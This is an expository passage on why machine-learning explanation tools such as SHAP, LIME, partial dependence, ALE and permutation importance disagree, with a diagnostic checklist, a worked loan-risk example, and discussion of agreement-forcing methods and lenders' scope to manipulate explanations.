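The choice of tool mattered less for predicting actual outcomes. On the classification tasks, Selbæk and Hammer used the AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The AUC was 0.917 for the original models, 0.895 for the SHAP curves, 0.890 for partial dependence, 0.870 for ALE and 0.845 for LIME.

Other quality scores can be worse guides to whether an explanation is wrong. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations and counted how often each of six scores rated the intact version better. Their own score did so 97% of the time and faithfulness correlation 98%, a difference too small to show which is better. Two scores that favor explanations that concentrate on few features rated the intact version better only about a third of the time, which is worse than chance. Adding noise to a curve often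 makes one feature stand out, which improves these two scores.

### Is agreement evidence that an explanation is right?

Agreement between methods might still show that an explanation is right, even if disagreement doesn't show that it is wrong. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) treats agreement as "a practical indicator of explanation robustness". Its software displays TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME attributions for a random forest side by side, and shows how many of the forest's decision rules use each range of a feature.

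In a forest trained to recognise bad credit risks among 1,000 German loan applicants, all three tools associated savings below 100 marks with higher risk. They also broadly agreed that long loans and large loans raised the risk. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues regard patterns that the tools agree on as less likely to be artefacts of one technique, but add that agreement doesn't show that the model is correct or fair, or that the patterns are causal.

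Agreement between tools is stronger evidence that they are right when their errors are independent. Suppose each of two tools identifies the right top feature 80% of the time, and otherwise identifies one of four wrong features at random. If their errors are independent, both are right in 64% of cases, and both identify the same wrong feature in 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/4 = 1% of cases. When they agree, they are therefore right 64 times out of 65. If they always make the same errors, they agree every time but are still right only 80% of the time, so their agreement adds no evidence.

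Two of the tools in *XALIGN*, TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP, both estimate SHAP values, so agreement between them mainly confirms the calculation. Disagreement between them is more worrying than disagreement with LIME. For applicants' ages, TreeSHAP and LIME showed similar patterns, while KernelSHAP's values were close to zero except for the youngest people. If TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP explained the same output with the same background data and replacement rule, at least one of them was inaccurate. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues judged agreement by eye, so their study doesn't measure how often the tools agreed or how often that agreement was justified.

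Tools with different formulas can still share an error. Permutation importance, partial dependence and marginal SHAP all evaluate the model at artificial combinations of feature values, so the same bad extrapolation can affect all three. In the Boston house-price regression that Borgonovo and colleagues studied, bad extrapolation produced absurd values for both permutation importance and SHAP.

Attribution tools can agree and still mislead, even when the model is linear. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, with variance 1, and the model is f = 5·x2 − 4·x1. Partial dependence, ALE and LIME (using the feature values) all give a slope of −4 for x1 and 5 for x2. Marginal SHAP values have the same coefficients, and permutation importance ranks x2 first. But the prediction equals x1 in every real case, so an analyst who concluded that people with a high x1 get low predictions would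 be wrong, although all five tools agree. Conditional SHAP instead credits the two features equally. In this example, it better describes how predictions vary among real cases, though the other tools better describe the formula.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* describes how agreement between methods can also mislead people about suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome but help a model remove noise from other features. Suppose x1 is a thermometer reading, equal to the true temperature plus an error, and x2 measures that error. The model f = x1 − x2 then predicts the temperature exactly, even though x2 is unrelated to it. Permutation importance, partial dependence, LIME and both kinds of SHAP all give importance to suppressors. The model does use x2, but a scientist would be wrong to take the methods' agreement as evidence that x2 is associated with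 temperature.

Many researchers draw such conclusions about the world. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% used the explanations to make claims about the data. They then simulated data from known linear rules and tested whether the two tools could recover the signs of the true effects, their order and the most important ones. The tools typically failed, even when the features were independent and the model was accurate.

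Part of SHAP's failure follows from its definition. A feature with a positive coefficient gets a negative SHAP value whenever it is below its mean. Dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean brought the results closer to the true effects. Combining SHAP and LIME explanations of the same model did not help much. Averaging explanations over several accurate models was more promising, perhaps because different models make different errors, whereas two tools applied to one model both reflect that model's errors.

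Oh likewise warns that agreement between two methods can't by itself show that either is faithful to the model. Agreement is more informative when a particular problem would probably have made the tools disagree. For example, if partial dependence and ALE give similar curves for strongly correlated features, bad extrapolation is unlikely to have distorted the partial dependence curve much, because ALE stays closer to the data. Agreement between partial dependence and marginal SHAP doesn't offer the same reassurance, because both would use the same artificial cases.

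## Finding the cause of a disagreement and responding to it

To find out why two tools disagree, an analyst can change one setting at a time and check whether the disagreement shrinks. Simple mismatches, such as one tool explaining a probability and the other a log-odds, are worth checking first because they can be mistaken for the effects of interactions or correlated features.

Sarpong and Commey propose a short protocol in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*:

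1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features.
2. Compare their replacement rules and reference values.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by comparing it with a run that uses more samples.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the methods match in all these respects.

The protocol covers only local explanations, so it doesn't address the model's errors or the way a tool summarises many cases. Sarpong and Commey also hold that a disagreement tells the analyst about the model only to the extent that the methods share the same choices. This is too strict if the analyst knows exactly which choice differs. For example, LIME's slope for a linear model is the same at every kernel width, so a slope that changes with the width is evidence that the model is not linear.

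### An order of checks

The following order covers all five tools:

1. Confirm that both tools explain the same model and output scale, with the same features and data. SHAP values and the reference prediction must add up to the prediction. If they add up to a probability while the other tool explains log-odds, the scale is a cause.
2. Run each tool several times with different random seeds, and once with many more samples. If two runs of one tool differ about as much as the two tools do, sampling noise could explain the conflict.
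3. Summarise the same cases in the same way. If the ranking changes when squares replace absolute values, rare large effects are a cause.
4. Compute permutation importance on training data and on test data. A feature with a much lower score on test data has probably helped the model fit noise. Then use the model's own predictions as the outcomes. If the conflict with SHAP shrinks, the model's errors are a cause.
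5. Compare partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance on the same background data, and draw ICE curves. If a feature's importance rises from the first tool to the last and its ICE curves are not parallel, interactions are a cause.
6. Compare marginal and conditional versions of the same tool, and partial dependence with ALE. A gap points to correlated features.
7. Convert LIME's slopes into contributions, then run LIME at several widths, with enough samples for the narrowest. If the results change with the width, the size of the neighbourhood is a cause.

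Matching the output scales in the first check can cause a problem if it means converting probabilities to log-odds. A random forest often returns probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, whose log-odds are infinite, so the analyst has to cap them. Selbæk and Hammer found that on one dataset, where 60% of the predictions were this extreme, the cap distorted the results so much that an additive summary of the model had an R² of −2.11. They therefore explain classifiers on the probability scale.

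For the sixth check, switching between TreeSHAP's two variants is a poor substitute for a real conditional calculation, because the path-dependent variant is only partly conditional. When Selbæk and Hammer rebuilt predictions from each variant, the average scores differed by only 0.0004, although the features in their real data depend on one another. If the check shows a gap, the analyst should also look at the predictions for the artificial cases. Values far outside the range of predictions for real cases indicate bad extrapolation.

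The table below starts from what an analyst is likely to notice and gives the number of the check that can confirm the cause.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values do not add up to the prediction | different output scales or a software error | 1 |
| A category such as occupation ranks high in one tool and low in another | one tool splits it into several columns | 1 |
| Features with similar scores swap places between runs | sampling noise | 2 |
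| Squares and absolute values give different rankings | rare large effects | 3 |
| High average SHAP value, but permutation importance near zero on test data | the model has fitted noise | 4 |
| Flat partial dependence curve, but high permutation importance | interaction | 5 |
| A feature the model never uses gets credit | conditional replacement with correlated features | 6 |
| Partial dependence and ALE curves have different shapes | correlated features combined with interactions | 6 |
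| Shuffling one feature makes the model far worse than guessing the average | extrapolation | 6 |
| LIME and SHAP give opposite signs | a slope compared with a contribution | 7 |
| LIME's ranking changes with its width | size of the neighbourhood | 7 |

### The refitting gain as a test for correlation

Conditional versions of the tools are hard to compute, so an analyst may want an easier way to check whether correlation matters. Selbæk and Hammer propose one, the refitting gain, based on their method of rebuilding a model's predictions by adding up its partial dependence curves. It is the percentage by which R² on test data rises when they rescale each curve to fit the model's predictions before adding the curves up.

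If the features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is already the best additive summary of the model, so refitting can't improve it. A clear improvement from refitting therefore suggests that the features depend on one another.

Suppose two warning flags are each on for a quarter of loan applicants, and a model returns 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. Each partial dependence curve rises by 1/4, the share of applicants for whom the other flag is on. If the flags always coincide, the prediction rises by 1 when both switch on, but the sum of the curves rises by only 1/2. The sum leaves out half of the variation, so its R² is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. Doubling both curves raises R² to 1, a refitting gain of 33%. If the flags were independent, the best multiplier would be 1 and the gain would be zero.

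Selbæk and Hammer tested the idea on simulated data with eight features and 2,000 cases, where they could set the correlation between the features. The gains for partial dependence, in percent, were:

| Correlation | Gradient boosting | Neural network | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (five designs) | −0.1 to 0.3 | −0.3 to 0.3 | −4.1 to −1.5 | −0.4 to 0.1 |
| 0.30 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
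| 0.60 | 4.8 | 18 | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| 0.85 | 7.1 | 59 | 3.9 | 38 |

An analyst has to calibrate the gain for each type of model. A gain of 0.9% for a random forest is well above the negative values that forests had with independent features, even though it looks negligible. The analyst could get a baseline by shuffling every column independently, which removes the correlation, and computing the gain for the same model on the shuffled data.

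The gain also does not measure the strength of the correlation. At a correlation of 0.85, the gain was 59% for the neural network and 3.9% for the forest. Selbæk and Hammer suggest, but did not test, that the gains differ because a forest's predictions stay within a limited range outside the data, while the smoother models can extrapolate to extreme values that distort the height of their curves.

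A gain of zero doesn't rule out correlation. In an additive model, the partial dependence curves add up to the model exactly, however correlated the features are. Even with the two warning flags, the gain would be zero if each flag were on for half of the applicants, because the two curves would then add up to the right height. Anything else that distorts the height of the curves, such as LIME's penalty, can also produce a gain, so the test works better with partial dependence.

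Selbæk and Hammer estimate that leaving the curves unscaled lowers R² by 1% to 2% at the correlations typical of real tabular data. But on the real datasets they tested, rescaling raised the average score for partial dependence by about 15%.

### Two causes in one loan model

Suppose a lender predicts the risk of default, in percentage points, from four features:

risk = 20 + 3·debt + 4·job·term + 2.5·channel

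Each feature is 1 or −1, and all combinations are equally common. A value of 1 means high debt, a temporary job, a long loan, or an application through a broker. The true risk follows the same formula without the last term, so the model should not use the application channel. With about 250 training cases, a useless feature gets a coefficient at least as large as the channel's by chance about a third of the time.

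Debt ranks first and channel second by average absolute SHAP value, with job and term in the bottom two places. Permutation importance on test data swaps the pairs, with job and term tied for first and debt and channel at the bottom.

| Quantity | Debt | Job | Term | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, average absolute value | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Permutation, test data | 18 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Permutation, training data | 18 | 32 | 32 | 12.5 |
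| Partial dependence, variance | 9 | 0 | 0 | 6.25 |
| SHAP, average square | 9 | 4 | 4 | 6.25 |
| Permutation with predictions as outcomes, halved | 9 | 16 | 16 | 6.25 |

The first three checks find nothing. Both tools explain the same output, the analyst has used enough data to make the noise small, and squaring the SHAP values leaves their order unchanged.

The fourth check reveals the first cause. The permutation importance of channel is 12.5 on the training data but 0 on the test data, so the model has fitted noise. (The training figure assumes a least-squares fit to a balanced sample.) This explains only why channel ranks so low by permutation importance. If permutation importance is calculated with the model's predictions as the outcomes, channel regains its importance, but job and term still rank first by permutation importance and last by SHAP.

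The fifth check explains the remaining disagreement. All three tools agree on debt and channel, but job and term each have an importance of 0 by partial dependence, 4 by SHAP and 16 by permutation. (The permutation scores are halved to put them on the same scale as the other two.) The ICE curves for job confirm that it interacts with term. Going from a permanent to a temporary job raises the predicted risk by 8 points for long loans and lowers it by 8 points for short ones.

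The sixth check finds no further cause, because the features are independent. The seventh matters if the analyst also uses LIME. For an applicant with a value of 1 on all four features, LIME's coefficients, before its penalty, are 6 for debt and 5 for channel at any kernel width. These are twice the SHAP values because LIME compares a value of 1 with −1 rather than with the average. The same interaction makes the coefficients for job and term depend on the width. Both are 0.9 at the package's default width of 1.5 but 7.3 at 0.4.

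Each cause calls for a different response. The lender can remove the channel and retrain the model. The interaction may be real, so it belongs in the explanation. The lender can show it by treating job and term as a single feature, and *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* studies groupings of this kind. All three tools give the combined feature an importance of 16. The lender can also show the interaction by splitting the data into regions, in this case long and short loans.

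### Methods that produce agreement

Some researchers try to produce agreement without looking for the cause of the disagreement. *AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) averages the ranks that different methods give to each feature. A refined version gives more weight to methods that agree with the others. To measure agreement between two methods, it checks whether cases with similar explanations under one also have similar explanations under the other.

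Pirie and colleagues explained neural networks on eight datasets with five methods, including LIME and two versions of SHAP. They used the combined ranks as feature weights in a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts from the five most similar cases. For local explanations, the refined version did at least as well as plain averaging on seven datasets. But it beat an unweighted nearest-neighbour model on only two datasets and did worse on three. The test also measures whether the weights help predict the outcome, not whether they describe the neural network.

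In the loan model, averaging the SHAP and permutation ranks puts debt first, job and term next, and channel last. This ranking doesn't measure what either tool measures. It hides the 5 points that the model adds to the predicted risk of everyone who applies through a broker, and it doesn't show the interaction.

*Why Don't XAI Techniques Agree?* (Roy, Laberge and colleagues, 2022) studies explanations of models that predict software defects. According to Pirie and colleagues, its method takes the top features from LIME and SHAP and marks those to which both tools give the same sign. This leaves a reader fewer conflicts to sort out, but it also drops features on which the tools disagree even though both are right. For f = x² at x = −2, the SHAP value is positive and the slope is negative, so the method would reject the model's only feature. For the loan model, the top-two lists have no features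 in common, so an analyst who reported only shared features would have nothing to report.

Laberge and colleagues object that neither averaging nor filtering shows why the tools disagree. Averaging is more reasonable when the results estimate the same quantity with independent errors, as with repeated runs of LIME at the same settings, because it reduces the noise without changing what is being estimated.

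*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* instead changes the model, by penalising a neural network during training if two gradient methods, Vanilla Gradient and Integrated Gradients, give poorly correlated scores. On California housing data, pairwise rank agreement between these two methods rose from 87% to 96% on new cases. Agreement between LIME and SmoothGrad rose from 56% to 79%, although neither was part of the penalty.

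The cost in accuracy was small at the setting used in most of the experiments:

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Trained for agreement | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 84.9% | 83.2% | 81.5% |
| Electricity | 81.3% | 80.1% | 73.3% |
| Bank marketing | 79.1% | 79.0% | 74.4% |

Other settings reduced accuracy more. A version of the penalty that compared only the raw scores, not the ranks, lowered it to 80.3% on the housing data, below the linear model's accuracy.

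The networks also became more linear as the penalty grew. Laberge and colleagues point out that this fits their theorem on additive models. But when the researchers instead made networks more linear by penalising large weights, agreement barely improved. A likely reason is that some methods in the study measure slopes and others measure contributions, which can rank features differently even in a linear model. For f = 2·x1 + x2 at (0.1, 1), the slopes are 2 and 1, but the contributions relative to zero are 0.2 and 1.

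To check that the explanations were still informative, the researchers added random features and counted how often one appeared among the top five features. For LIME on the electricity data, the share fell from 11.8% to 9.1% with the penalty. They conclude that training for agreement does not corrupt the explanations, but for SHAP on the housing data the share rose from 8.7% to 20.4%.

Training for agreement can't be used to explain a model already in use, because it produces a different model. If the tools disagree because of a real interaction, such as the one between job and term, the penalty may produce a model that leaves that interaction out. The explanations would then agree, but the model would be worse.

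*EXAGREE* (2024) also changes the model, by searching among nearly equally accurate models for the one whose explanation best matches what stakeholders expect. This may be useful if the stakeholders know the subject well. But if they don't expect a model to use the sales channel, the search could favour one that uses it but whose explanation doesn't show this.

### Matching questions to tools

Choosing a tool to fit the question being asked avoids many conflicts, because usually only one of the conflicting answers is relevant to that question. Many analysts choose by habit or rule of thumb instead. The table gives a starting point for common questions.

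| Purpose | Question | Tool and variant | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Has the model fitted noise? | permutation importance on training and test data, with average SHAP values | SHAP shows what the model uses, and the test score shows whether that helps |
| Auditing | Does the model use this column? | ICE curves and marginal SHAP values | neither gives credit to an unused column |
| Auditing | Does the model use a proxy for this characteristic? | conditional SHAP values, then a comparison of decisions between groups | other columns can carry the same information |
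| Explaining a decision | Why is this prediction above average? | marginal SHAP values with a stated reference | they add up to the gap |
| Explaining a decision | What change would alter it? | new predictions for realistic changes | an attribution does not give the effect of a particular change |
| Learning about the world | Which features add information about the outcome? | retraining without single features and groups | a fixed model may ignore a useful feature |
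| Learning about the world | What would happen if we changed this feature? | partial dependence with a causal diagram | its formula matches a causal adjustment under the right conditions |

For tree-based models of tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend using marginal TreeSHAP by default and also discussing conditional values when features are structurally connected, such as when one column is calculated from another. That default suits questions about the model but not searching for proxies.

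Questions about the world need the most caution. Sarpong and Commey list three claims they have seen in published applied papers: that a feature caused a prediction, that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by its attribution, and that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. No standard attribution method supports any of these without strong further assumptions. The second claim also confuses a contribution with a slope.

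### Who chooses the explanation

The person who chooses the tool may prefer a particular answer. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative from adversarial situations. A team debugging its own model has no reason to mislead itself, and several different explanations may help it find a fault. But a bank that has refused a loan has an incentive to choose an explanation that is hard to contest, because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision.

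*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) describes three ways a provider can manipulate an explanation without changing the model or the data. The provider can switch to another tool, change a tool's settings, or rerun a tool that uses random sampling until it gives a convenient result. Each explanation is still technically correct, so checking the calculation would not reveal the manipulation.

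In the loan model, the lender can hide the role of the sales channel by reporting permutation importance on test data, which is 0, and the role of job type by reporting the partial dependence curve, which is flat. The lender can also rerun a tool until it gives the desired ranking. In the earlier example, a single shuffle reversed the ranking of two features about a quarter of the time, so the chance that at least one of ten shuffles would reverse it is about 94%.

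Goethals and colleagues give a real example of disagreement between counterfactual explanations, which state a change that would have reversed a decision. They applied ten algorithms to one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One found no explanation, and the others gave widely different ones. By choosing among the algorithms, a lender could include any of the 14 features in its explanation.

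One remedy is to commit to a written record of the question and settings before anyone sees the results. A lender that does this can't switch to partial dependence after SHAP produces an unwelcome result. The record would include the model version, output scale, features, background data, replacement rule, tool, number of samples, random seed and method of summarising cases. Sarpong and Commey's ten-item reporting checklist covers most of these, although its purpose is to make results reproducible.

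The remedy is weaker if the lender writes the record itself, because it can first try every tool in private. A regulator or the applicant's representative could choose the settings instead. But a lender that knows the settings in advance can still adapt its model to them, as Frye and colleagues did when they trained a model to have a marginal SHAP value of zero for sex. An auditor therefore needs some tests that the lender can't predict.

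Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with enough access to check explanations properly often doesn't need them, and would do better to test the decisions directly. In the loan model, the examiner can test the effect of the sales channel with two predictions, by submitting the same application once through a broker and once without. The predicted risk differs by 5 points. Attributions can still help with the harder task of finding which features to test. Bordt and colleagues conclude that anyone unwilling to leave the lender any discretion would have to forbid black-box models for such decisions and require interpretable or otherwise constrained ones.
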